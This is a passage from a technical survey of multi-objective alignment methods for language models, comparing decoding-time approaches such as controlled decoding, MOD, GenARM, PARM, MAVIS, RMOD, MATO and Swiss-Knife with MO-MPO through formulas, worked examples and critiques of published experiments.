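FUDGE can also combine attributes, by adding the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. This is correct only if the attributes are independent given the prefix. Yang and Klein assumed this for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, where it is plausible. It would not be plausible for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a completion that does well on one often does badly on the other. The base-model values $V_k$ can be added even when the rewards are correlated, but the correct whole-response values $V_\eta$ cannot. Controlled decoding's simple way of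 combining rewards therefore depends on the same approximation that narrows its objective.

### How good are the scorers?

Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorers on 1,500 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, counting how often the scorers gave the higher value to the response that people preferred.

| Accuracy on | Full reward model | CD-FUDGE | CD-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
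| Test pairs | 0.709 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Training pairs | 0.804 | 0.632 | 0.624 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the scorers' advantage over chance was well under two thirds of the reward model's. The responses in this test were complete, and a perfect scorer would have matched the reward model. In use, the scorers must judge unfinished text, which is harder. Mudgal and colleagues call the test a necessary but not sufficient sanity check, and they attribute the gap to noisy training data. The scorers were trained on Reddit conversations, so the change in the kind of text may also have contributed.

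Training the scorer on more data can improve steering. Han and colleagues trained scorers on 32,000, 64,000 and 96,000 examples. The prediction error fell from 0.85 to 0.81 and then 0.68, and the steered model's reward rose from 0.29 to 0.36 and then 0.41.

A scorer trained on the base model's text can also make errors because it has to evaluate text that the decoder has already steered. Zhou and colleagues address this by letting the steered model begin a response and the base model finish it, then adding the result to the training data. A second round of training on this data raised accuracy by about one percentage point on both sets of validation problems.

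A scorer trained for one base model can also steer others, even though it predicts how the original model would finish the response. Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-Q scorers with PaLM 2-XXS and used them, without retraining, to steer PaLM 2-XS towards more helpful and harmless responses and the larger PaLM 2-S towards longer ones. In both cases the results were about as good as best-of-$K$ with the new model. A scorer also worked on a DPO-tuned version of the base model. At a total drift of about 5 nats, DPO combined with CD-Q at $K=8$ did about as well as CD-Q alone at $K=32$.

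The scorer can also be much smaller than the model it steers. Zhou and colleagues used one with 1 billion parameters to raise the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, whose parameters are not public, using only the five most likely next tokens that OpenAI's interface returned. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3.5 succeeded 62.8% of the time at searching for homes by calling software functions. A scorer with 1 billion parameters raised this to 84.5%.

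Steering with a scorer doesn't always help. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 8B, controlled decoding raised accuracy on GSM8K by almost nine percentage points but lowered it on the harder MATH problems, from 25.4% to 24.9%.

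## How have later decoding methods combined several objectives?

Controlled decoding uses a weighted sum of value functions, one for each reward. This has three problems. The value functions predict the reward for what the base model would write without guidance, a reward with large units can dominate the sum, and someone has to choose the weights. Later methods address these problems separately, and some replace the value functions with models that are easier to obtain.

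### Mixing models tuned for one objective each

A developer may already have a fine-tuned model for each objective. Rewarded soups averages the parameters of such models. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the models' next-token probabilities instead.

Suppose that training has taken each model exactly to the exponential tilt for its own reward, all at the same temperature:

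$$\pi_k(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_k(x,y)/\eta}}{Z_k(x)}$$

Raising each model's probability to the power $w_k$ and multiplying the results gives

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_k w_k}}{\prod_k Z_k(x)^{w_k}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac1\eta\sum_k w_kR_k(x,y)\right)$$

The weights sum to one, so the base model's probability keeps its original power in the product. The constants $Z_k$ depend only on the prompt, so renormalising removes them and leaves the base model exponentially tilted by the weighted sum of the rewards. MORLHF would need a new training run to reach the same policy. The decoder doesn't use the rewards directly, so it can also combine models trained with DPO, which have no separate reward model.

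Rewarded soups gave this result in the three-parameter model, whose parameters were log-probabilities. MOD averages log-probabilities in every case, so the tuned models don't have to be close in parameter space, or even the same size, as long as they share a tokenizer. Shi and colleagues combined 13-billion-parameter DPO models with a 7-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary supervised learning, although the identity doesn't strictly cover the smaller model because it was trained without a KL penalty. Some weights can also be negative, which pushes the output away from the corresponding objectives.

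The scale of each reward still matters, because a model tuned on a reward with a larger numerical range moves further from the reference model and dominates the product. If the models were trained with different temperatures $\eta_k$, the effective weights would be $w_k/\eta_k$.

The identity concerns whole responses, and a decoder can't list them all. MOD therefore applies the same product to one token at a time and picks the token $z$ with the highest score:

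$$\arg\max_z\;\prod_k\pi_k(z\mid x,y_{\le t})^{w_k}$$

To see what this leaves out, add up the whole-response product over every response that begins with the prefix and $z$. The result is the token's score multiplied by

$$A(z)=\sum_{c}\;\prod_k\pi_k(c\mid x,y_{\le t},z)^{w_k}$$

where $c$ runs over all the ways to finish the response. With non-negative weights, this factor is 1 if the tuned models agree on how to continue after $z$, and smaller if they disagree. The tokenwise rule ignores it, so it overrates tokens that lead to disagreement.

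The three replies with rewards of (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) show how much this can matter. Suppose the frank answer and the refusal both begin with "I", while the careful answer begins with "Ask". At $\eta=1$, the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model each give "I" a probability of 0.741, but the first favours the frank answer and the second favours the refusal. The factor $A$ is 1 for "Ask" and 0.425 for "I". With equal weights, sampling from the two products gives these probabilities.

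| Product applied to | Frank | Careful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 |
| One token at a time | 0.370 | 0.259 | 0.370 |

The compromise goes from the most likely reply to the least likely. Always picking the highest-scoring token would rule it out altogether.

Shi and colleagues justify picking the maximum with a theorem about whole responses. Among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold, the one with the highest product is also the most probable under the base model. They search for this response one token at a time and expect to lose little as a result. The loss is large in the example, but real models usually generate many more words after the first, which leaves more chances to make up for a poor first choice.

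MOD has to run every tuned model for each token and keep them all in memory. Storing each model as an adapter on one shared model reduces the memory needed but not the number of model runs per token. MOD also always takes the top token, so it doesn't define a distribution to sample from. Shi and colleagues therefore could not measure its drift and printed example responses instead.

### Reward models that score each token

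Fine-tuning a copy of a large model for every objective takes a lot of computation. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) leaves the large model frozen and trains a smaller one to score each token, because an ordinary reward model gives unreliable scores for unfinished text and finishing the response for every candidate token is slow.

Their autoregressive reward model has the same architecture as a language model. Its reward for a response is the log-probability that it assigns to that response, which is a sum over tokens:

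$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Training uses pairs of responses and the Bradley–Terry loss. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})-\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})\Bigr)$$

where $\beta_r$ is a constant. Nobody has to label individual tokens. In one example, a model trained on harmlessness preferences gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in a reply about handling disagreement, and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

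For several objectives, the developer trains one such model per objective, and the decoder samples from

$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\prod_k\pi_{r,k}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})^{w_k/\eta}$$

This replaces each tuned model in MOD's rule with the base model multiplied by $\pi_{r,k}^{1/\eta}$. A reward model with 7 billion parameters can therefore steer a model with 70 billion, and the developer can adjust the temperature afterwards.

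Xu and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can steer the base model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model can. Part of the proof is that, for any reward $r$, the function $\log\bigl(e^{r(x,y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}\bigr)$ is a log-probability that differs from $r$ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the optimal policy is the same. But the loss compares only whole responses, while the decoder renormalises after every token, so a reward model that fits the preferences perfectly can still lead to the error in the table above.

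Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, make two criticisms of GenARM. It has to run a separate reward model for every objective at each token, and because those models train without knowledge of one another, their combined guidance may not match the requested weights. PARM trains a single token-level reward model that takes the weights as an input. The decoding rule becomes

$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\pi_{\theta(w)}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})^{1/\eta}$$

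The table compares the three methods for $N$ objectives.

| Method | What the developer trains | What runs for each token |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | $N$ copies of the language model | The $N$ tuned copies |
| GenARM | $N$ reward models | The base model and $N$ reward models |
| PARM | 1 reward model | The base model and 1 reward model |

The weights enter PARM through its adapters. PARM puts a small square matrix between the two matrices, $B$ and $A$, that make up an ordinary adapter:

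$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+s\,\bigl(B_1W_1A_1+B_2\,W_2(w)\,A_2\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the frozen parameters and $s$ is a constant. The first product is the same for every user and holds what the objectives have in common. In the second product, a linear layer turns the requested weights into the entries of $W_2$. Lin and colleagues show that for fixed $B$ with $r$ columns and fixed $A$ with $r$ rows, the middle matrix can combine $r^2$ independent patterns instead of $r$. This lets a few numbers reshape the whole adapter when the weights change, though the middle matrix adds nothing for any single set of weights, since $B$ could absorb it.

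The criticism of separate training is harder to assess. If every reward model were exact and the decoder could work with whole responses, adding separately trained rewards would give the right policy for any weights. Any mismatch must come from the tokenwise approximation, errors in the reward models or differences in scale, and joint training may compensate for some of these. However, adding an objective to a jointly trained reward model requires retraining all of it, whereas GenARM needs only one more reward model. *UniARM* (2026) follows PARM with another unified reward model.

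### Values that account for later steering

In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) return to value functions. Like Q♯, their method is meant to correct controlled decoding's tendency to underrate tokens that lead to good but unlikely continuations.

Suppose that after token A the base model reaches a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets nothing, while token B always leads to 0.3. Under the base model A is worth 0.1, so it loses to B. The value that allows for later steering, the $V_\eta$ of the previous section, is much higher at $\eta=0.1$:

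$$V_\eta(\text{A})=0.1\,\log\bigl(0.1\,e^{1/0.1}+0.9\,e^{0}\bigr)\approx0.77$$

After choosing A, a steered decoder can reach the reward of 1 almost every time. Making an outcome with probability 0.1 nearly certain requires a drift of about $\log 10=2.3$ nats, so with a penalty of 0.1 per nat, the value of A is about $1-0.23=0.77$. The value of B is 0.3 either way. If A and B are equally likely under the base model, controlled decoding chooses A with probability 0.12, while the optimal policy chooses it with probability 0.99.

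Carleton and colleagues object that when high rewards are rare, Q♯'s training data may contain too few of them to estimate the average of $e^{r/\eta}$. MAVIS instead retrains its value models on text that it has already steered. Each round has three steps:

1. The current steered model writes responses that branch at random points, so that several endings share each prefix. In the first round, the base model writes them.
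2. A reward model scores the finished responses, and each prefix gets the average score of the endings below it, optionally minus a penalty for drift.
3. The value model learns to predict these averages and steers the next round.

In the example, one extra round is enough. The first value model already predicts which continuation of A earns 1, so the steered decoder chooses it after A with probability 0.9996. The average reward after A is then almost 1, and subtracting $\eta$ times the drift after A gives A a value of 0.77. Without this penalty, A would have a value of about 1 and rank above a guaranteed reward of 0.9, which is a mistake at this temperature.

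Carleton and colleagues prove that repeating such updates never lowers the value of the steered policy, assuming exact values and updates for every prefix and token. In practice, training uses only sampled responses, so poor early values can make A too rare to learn from. If the base model chose A only 1% of the time, steering with the first value model would lower that to about 0.14%, or one response in 730, and the next round of samples might contain no examples of A.

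For several objectives, MAVIS trains one value model for each and decodes with controlled decoding's formula:

$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac1\eta\sum_k w_kV_k^*(x,y_{\le t},z)\right)$$

It computes this only for the base model's most likely tokens. Each $V_k^*$ comes from text steered towards objective $k$ alone, so it assumes that all later tokens will serve that objective. This assumption is the "illusion of control" that MO-MPO avoids.

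Carleton and colleagues compared MAVIS with PARM on PKU-SafeRLHF, using Alpaca 7B as the base model. When all the weight was on helpfulness, MAVIS's helpfulness reward was 36% higher than PARM's, and when all the weight was on harmlessness, its harmlessness reward was 22% higher. MAVIS's Pareto front also lay beyond most of PARM's points. Its scoring models were much smaller, as they were built from TinyLlama, while PARM's started from Alpaca.

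The percentages are less informative than they look because a learned reward has no natural zero. A rise from 2 to 2.72 is 36%, but if every score were 10 points higher, the same gain would be 6%. The test used only the first 100 of the 1,500 prompts in PARM's own evaluation. To make PARM's settings similar to MAVIS's, it also raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 and doubled the reward model's usual influence. According to the description of the experiments, Carleton and colleagues added training rounds until MAVIS beat the baselines' average reward on the test prompts at similar or lower drift, so the test prompts were part of the tuning.

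In a separate comparison judged by Qwen 2.5 72B, MAVIS beat PARM 52% of the time at equal weights, over 100 prompts judged in both orders, which is well within chance. Against MOD on HH-RLHF, MAVIS won 56.5% of comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 59.5% with the 13-billion version. Together, the results suggest that retraining raises the rewards it targets, but they don't show that readers would notice the difference from PARM. Carleton and colleagues concede that training MAVIS is more complex than fine-tuning one model per objective, and may take longer.

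### Weights that protect the worst objective

All the methods so far need someone to supply the weights. Son and colleagues consider the case where nobody knows the right weights but no objective should do badly. Their robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) chooses the weights itself at every block of text, so as to protect whichever objective is doing worst. For a block $z$, it solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{w}\;\;\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\bigl[V_k(x,y_{\le t},z)\bigr]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

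where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The smallest weighted average of several numbers is the lowest of them, so the inner minimum is the expected value of the worst objective. The policy raises that value as far as the price of drift allows.

Solving for a distribution over every possible block would be hopeless, but the problem shrinks to one number per objective. The expression is linear in $w$ and concave in $\pi$, so a standard minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. For fixed weights, the best policy is the familiar tilt by $\sum_kw_kV_k$. Substituting it back leaves

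$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac1\eta\sum_kw_kV_k(x,y_{\le t},z)\right)\right]$$

This function is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. Its slope in the direction of $w_k$ is proportional to the expected value of objective $k$ under the tilted policy. So at the minimum, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has an expected value at least as high.

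For the question about the dose of a medicine, for example, equal weights at $\eta=0.25$ gave an expected helpfulness of 0.43 and an expected harmlessness of 0.70. The solution to RMOD's optimisation problem puts a weight of about 0.75 on helpfulness, which makes both values 0.58.

The algorithm approximates this solution by sampling $K$ blocks from the base model and evaluating each one on every objective. It starts with equal weights, updates them for a fixed number of gradient steps, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. However, the expected values are equal under the random policy, and a single choice can't reproduce them. In the example, always choosing "Adults", which has the highest weighted value, would give a helpfulness of 0.8 and a harmlessness of only 0.4. Later blocks can correct some of this imbalance because the algorithm recomputes the weights for each block.

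Son and colleagues report that RMOD spreads its weights almost equally when $\eta$ is large and concentrates them on one objective when $\eta$ is small. The exact solution for the medicine question does the reverse. The weight on helpfulness is 1 at $\eta=1$, because the policy can't move far enough to stop helpfulness from being the worst objective, and it falls to 0.75 at $\eta=0.25$ and 0.57 at $\eta=0.1$. Stopping early may also explain this difference. RMOD's gradient steps get smaller as $\eta$ grows, so when $\eta$ is large the algorithm probably stops while the weights are still close to equal.

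All the experiments used Gemma 2 2B as the base model and value functions trained as in CD-FUDGE. The main measure was the worst-case win rate, the share of prompts on which a response's lowest reward is higher than that of the base model's response. On HH-RLHF, RMOD's rate was up to 20% higher than those of the other decoding baselines. MOD had a lower worst-case reward than controlled decoding with equal weights at all six settings, though MOD generated one response while controlled decoding chose among 16 candidates for every block. On UltraFeedback, which had five objectives, equal weights lowered safety while improving the other objectives, whereas RMOD raised safety with smaller losses elsewhere.

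To test larger numbers of objectives, Son and colleagues used the ten most common entries in ValuePrism, a dataset of human values, rights and duties such as autonomy and compassion. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights for every number of objectives they tried, up to ten. Both methods did worse with more objectives, and adding the objectives in reverse order didn't change the pattern. With ten objectives, the 16 sampled blocks may well include none that is good on all of them.

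RMOD's advantage was smaller when GPT-4o judged the responses than when the reward models did. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's judgements gave RMOD a worst-case win rate of 59.1%, compared with 57.6% for controlled decoding with equal weights. If GPT-4o judged the same 1,024 prompts as the main test, the gap is about one standard error. RMOD is slightly slower than controlled decoding, taking 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens compared with 3.14. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on RMOD's responses, which cut the time to 0.32 seconds and kept most of the benefit, with a win rate of 57.9%.

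RMOD removes the need to choose weights but depends heavily on the reward models' units. It finds the worst objective by comparing scores for different objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Adding 10 to every harmlessness reward would not change how a weighted sum ranks responses, but it would make RMOD stop protecting harmlessness.

A user may also have some idea of the right weights and want only a safeguard. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, let the weights move away from the user's choice $w^{0}$ at a price $\tau$. If $\hat R_k$ is the reward that objective $k$ has accumulated so far in the response, minimising $\sum_kw_k\hat R_k+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,w^{0})$ gives

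$$w_k\;\propto\;w_k^{0}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\hat R_k}{\tau}\right)$$

This formula is an exponential tilt of the weights, with the sign reversed so that objectives with lower accumulated totals gain weight. It needs no iterative search. If two objectives start with equal weights and have accumulated totals of 2 and 0, then at $\tau=1$ their weights become 0.12 and 0.88.

MATO also needs no training. It runs the base model separately with an instruction for each objective, such as "use concise language". The reward for each objective is the log ratio between the probabilities with and without its instruction. The decoder multiplies the instructed distributions, as MOD does with those of tuned models, and includes in the product a distribution from a prompt containing all the instructions. It then amplifies the difference between this product and the base model's distribution.

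MATO was tested on a dataset that gives each question four preferences, with GPT-4o as the judge. Using Qwen3-8B, it scored 3.42 out of 5 on the preference it met least well, compared with 3.23 when the preferences were just put in the prompt. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the scores were 2.25 and 2.00. In a test on helpfulness and humour, MOD responded more smoothly than MATO to changes in the weights, but its rewards were generally lower. MOD took 0.12 seconds per token after 131 hours of training, and MATO took 0.16 seconds per token.

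### Removing reward scale at every step

Mixing, weighted values and worst-case weights all give different answers if one reward changes its units. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, standardise the scores before combining them. At each step, a small drafting model proposes seven candidate continuations. One DPO-trained adapter per objective then scores each candidate by the average log ratio per token between the adapted model and the frozen model, multiplied by a constant. Within the batch of seven, the score $\mu_{k,i}$ of candidate $i$ on objective $k$ becomes

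$$\hat\mu_{k,i}=\frac{\mu_{k,i}-\bar\mu_k}{\mathrm{std}(\mu_k)}$$

and the weighted sum uses these standardised scores. Without this step, an objective's influence is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. The median spreads were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty, so with equal weights honesty would have had only about 9% of the influence. As with GDPO, standardising also magnifies noise when all the candidates in a batch score about the same.

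Swiss-Knife also changes how the decoder chooses. Instead of taking the highest score, it compares candidates in pairs. Each candidate has a combined score $\mu_i$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_i$, and its rating is

$$\rho_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\frac12\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each term is the estimated probability that $i$ is better than $j$, minus one half. Suppose three candidates score 1.0, 0.8 and 0, with uncertainties of 2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their ratings are about 0.23, 0.46 and −0.69, so the second candidate overtakes the first because its advantage over the third is much more certain. If all the uncertainties were equal, the ratings would have the same order as the scores.

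In practice, the decoder estimates the ratings with a five-round tournament based on Elo, the chess rating system. Half of each comparison depends on the text's fluency, as measured by the drafting model. The decoder then samples a candidate, favouring those with high ratings and scores.

Karmakar and colleagues prove that a small error in the scores can completely change the choice of a decoder that takes the maximum, whereas the probabilities in their method change only gradually as the error grows. Much of this stability comes from sampling at random, so a decoder that sampled in proportion to $e^{\mu_i/T}$, with no pairwise comparison, would also be stable in this way.

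The evidence for the uncertainty estimates is weak as well. On 125 harmlessness prompts, shuffling the estimates among the candidates made no clear difference, so the estimates don't identify which scores are unreliable. Using them did reduce judged toxicity from 0.089 to 0.047, but the version without them also ran a tournament, so the result provides little evidence about whether pairwise comparison is better than taking the maximum.

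The main experiment compared six ways of generating text from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using 120 prompts and seven sets of weights on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. ARGS is an earlier method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Combined |
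|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Base model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

The base model with no steering came second. Either the four other methods made this model worse, or the experiment didn't apply them well. Those methods used their published default settings, while Karmakar and colleagues chose Swiss-Knife's settings by an automated search on each objective.

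MOD's scores in particular look like the result of a setup error. MOD refused 66.6% of the prompts. With all the weight on helpfulness, both MOD and rewarded soups reduce to the helpfulness-tuned model. Their sampling settings were the same, so if they also used the same adapters, they should have had nearly the same scores at that weighting. But rewarded soups scored 0.714 for quality and MOD scored 0.363. The comparison is therefore not good evidence about the method Shi and colleagues describe.

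A single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, scored every response. It belongs to the same family as the base model and the drafting model, and no people or other judges checked the ranking. When it rated identical responses twice in a separate test, the two sets of helpfulness scores had a correlation of only 0.27. Averaging over many responses reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce any consistent preference for a certain style.

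Such a preference could matter because a separate drafting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes every Swiss-Knife candidate instead of the base model. Qwen's developers had already tuned this drafting model to follow instructions. The experiment doesn't include it on its own, so part of Swiss-Knife's lead may be due to the drafting model's usual quality.

The weights had little effect. Across the seven settings, Swiss-Knife's combined score varied by 0.028, while the score of the base model, which ignores the weights, varied by 0.030. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 from two mixed settings. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the steering is weak. The seven settings are therefore close to seven repeats of the same 120 prompts, so the paper's very small p-values (below $10^{-14}$ for the lead over the base model) overstate the evidence.

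Standardising the scores seems to help. Without it, the combined score fell from 0.741 to 0.524 on half of the prompts, and honesty suffered most, as expected from the small spread of its scores. However, the test also removed the standardisation that balances the adapters' scores against the tournament ratings in the final choice, which typically left one term 524 times as large as the other. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of putting objectives on a common scale from that of balancing the final choice. Swiss-Knife is also slow, at 2.1 tokens per second compared with 8.1 for MOD and 24.5 for the base model.

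## What do the two approaches share, and where do they differ?

MO-MPO and controlled decoding both use the exponential tilt. For a single objective $k$, their rules are

$$\text{MO-MPO:}\quad q_k(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

$$\text{Controlled decoding:}\quad \pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V_k(x,y_{\le t},z)}{\eta}\right)$$

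For text, the state $s$ is the prompt and the unfinished response, and the action $a$ can be the next token $z$. If training starts from the base model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the first update and $Q_k$ equals $V_k$, so the two rules give the same distribution at the same temperature. MO-MPO then fits the model's parameters to this distribution and starts the next update from the new model. Controlled decoding samples a token from it and uses the base model again for the next token.

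### Restarting from the new policy or returning to the base model

Tilts accumulate when each one starts from the result of the last. With a fixed reward and temperature, $n$ exact updates multiply each base probability by $\exp(nR/\eta)$, which is equivalent to one update at temperature $\eta/n$. If we optimise the three replies with rewards of (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) for helpfulness alone at $\eta=1$, one update gives the frank answer a probability of 0.705, with a drift of 0.385 nats. After five updates, its probability is 0.993 and the drift is 1.06 nats. Controlled decoding starts from the base model each time, so the probability stays at 0.705 however often it runs. MO-MPO fixes the budget instead of the temperature, but its updates accumulate in the same way.

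Restarting has the advantage that MO-MPO relearns its Q-functions for each new policy, so its values reflect the steering added by earlier updates. Controlled decoding uses the base model's values, which don't reflect that steering.

MAVIS, the decoding method that retrains its value models on steered text, combines the two approaches. In the idealised version that Carleton and colleagues analyse, round $j$ uses

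$$\pi^{j}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{j-1}(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $Q^{j-1}$ is the value of the previous round's policy, minus $\eta$ times its future drift from the base model. Each round replaces the exponent instead of adding to it, so the tilts don't pile up. For the three replies, where the whole response is one action, every round would give the frank answer 0.705. Further rounds help only when there are later tokens to steer.

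Training can also return to the base model. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* treats closeness to an existing policy as a second objective, scored by the log ratio $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$. Giving this objective a weight $\alpha$ and the task $1-\alpha$, linear scalarisation leads to

$$q(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)}{\eta}+\frac{\alpha}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\right)$$

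If $\eta=\alpha$, the old policy cancels and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\bigl((1-\alpha)Q/\alpha\bigr)$, which is how controlled decoding tilts the base model at a temperature of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. A weight of $\alpha=0.2$ on staying close to the base model gives a temperature of 0.25. The paper uses this setting to learn from a fixed dataset, replacing the base model with the policy that produced the data.

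DiME, the same paper's algorithm, would anchor the policy differently. It would use the base model as a teacher with weight $\alpha$, making the fitted policy $(1-\alpha)\,q+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $q$ is the tilted distribution for the task. Every response then keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its base probability, but a rare response can still become common. If the base model gives a response a probability of one in a million and $q$ gives it a probability of almost one, then with $\alpha=0.5$ its probability rises to about one half, and the drift is about 6.2 nats.

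### Averaging distributions or adding values

With several objectives, MO-MPO's best fit is the average of the tilted distributions, while controlled decoding adds the values inside one exponential. For whole responses, this sum gives the weighted product that is also MOD's target. At $\eta=1$ with equal weights, the three replies have these probabilities.

| Distribution | Frank (4, 1) | Careful (3, 3) | Refusal (1, 4) |
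|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Harmlessness alone | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 |
| Average | 0.370 | 0.259 | 0.370 |
| Product | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 |

Averaging the helpfulness and harmlessness distributions favours the two extremes, while multiplying them favours the compromise. Averaging is equivalent to tossing a coin before each response to choose which distribution to use, so half of the time the response comes from a distribution that gives frank answers a high probability. In the product, a low probability under either distribution makes a reply less likely. The product excludes any reply that has zero probability under one objective, whereas the average can still give that reply a probability of up to one half.

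Both combinations minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences, in opposite directions:

$$\text{average}=\arg\min_\pi\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \text{product}=\arg\min_\pi\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q_k)$$

The first sum is large if some output is likely under one of the objectives but rare under $\pi$, and the second is large if $\pi$ often produces outputs that are unlikely under one of the objectives.

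The average is itself an exponential tilt, but for a different reward. Writing $Z_k$ for the normalising constant of $q_k$,

$$\sum_k w_k q_k(y)=\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{\eta}\right),\qquad S(y)=\eta\log\sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z_k}\,e^{R_k(y)/\eta}$$

The function $S$ is a soft maximum, which depends mostly on a reply's best score. In the example, the two constants are equal and cancel in comparisons between replies. The soft maximum is then 3.36 for both the frank answer and the refusal and 3 for the careful answer, while the ordinary mean is 2.5 for the first two and 3 for the careful answer.

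Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, make this distinction when combining robot skills. Using the soft maximum of two tasks' rewards trains a robot to do one task or the other, while using their sum trains it to do both. They argue that robots usually need to do both. An assistant that should be helpful and harmless also needs to meet both objectives.

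Whether a method targets an average or a product does not depend on whether it uses training or decoding. MORLHF trains a model on the weighted sum of the rewards, so it also targets the product. Only methods that fit one policy to a separate distribution for each objective, such as MO-MPO and DiME, target the average.

### Why small steps still reach the compromise

MO-MPO favours the extremes only when its steps are large. At a high temperature the exponential is nearly linear, so the average and the product are almost the same, as with the small budgets above. They differ in the next term of the approximation. When the constants $Z_k$ are equal, the soft maximum is approximately the weighted mean of a reply's scores plus their variance across the objectives divided by $2\eta$. The frank answer's scores of 4 and 1 have a variance of 2.25, so the variance term adds about $1.1/\eta$ to its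 mean and nothing to the careful answer's. At $\eta=10$ it adds about 0.11, well below the careful answer's lead of 0.5.

Many small averaged steps therefore give nearly the same result as one product. The table divides the same total tilt into more steps.

| Update | Frank | Careful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 averaged step at $\eta=1$ | 0.370 | 0.259 | 0.370 |
| 10 averaged steps at $\eta=10$ | 0.288 | 0.424 | 0.288 |
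| 100 averaged steps at $\eta=100$ | 0.275 | 0.449 | 0.275 |
| 1 product at $\eta=1$ | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 |

Repeating large steps makes the problem worse. At $\eta=1$, each averaged step multiplies the ratio of careful to frank answers by 0.70, so the careful answer eventually disappears. At $\eta=10$, each step multiplies the ratio by 1.04, so the careful answer eventually dominates.

This explains why MO-MPO reached the compromise in the three-action test by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who limited each change in the fitted policy to 0.001 nats.

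Even with small steps, MO-MPO differs from a fixed weighted sum because its temperatures change as the policy changes. In a three-action test, Abdolmaleki and colleagues kept the first objective's budget at 0.01 and raised the second's from 0 to 0.01. As the second budget rose, the final policy went from always choosing the first objective's best action, to mixing that action with the compromise, to always choosing the compromise. With fixed weights, the policies quickly settled on a single action. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suspect that this makes it harder for scalarisation to explore and find compromises in more difficult tasks, but this test can't show whether it does.

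### When adding values is exact

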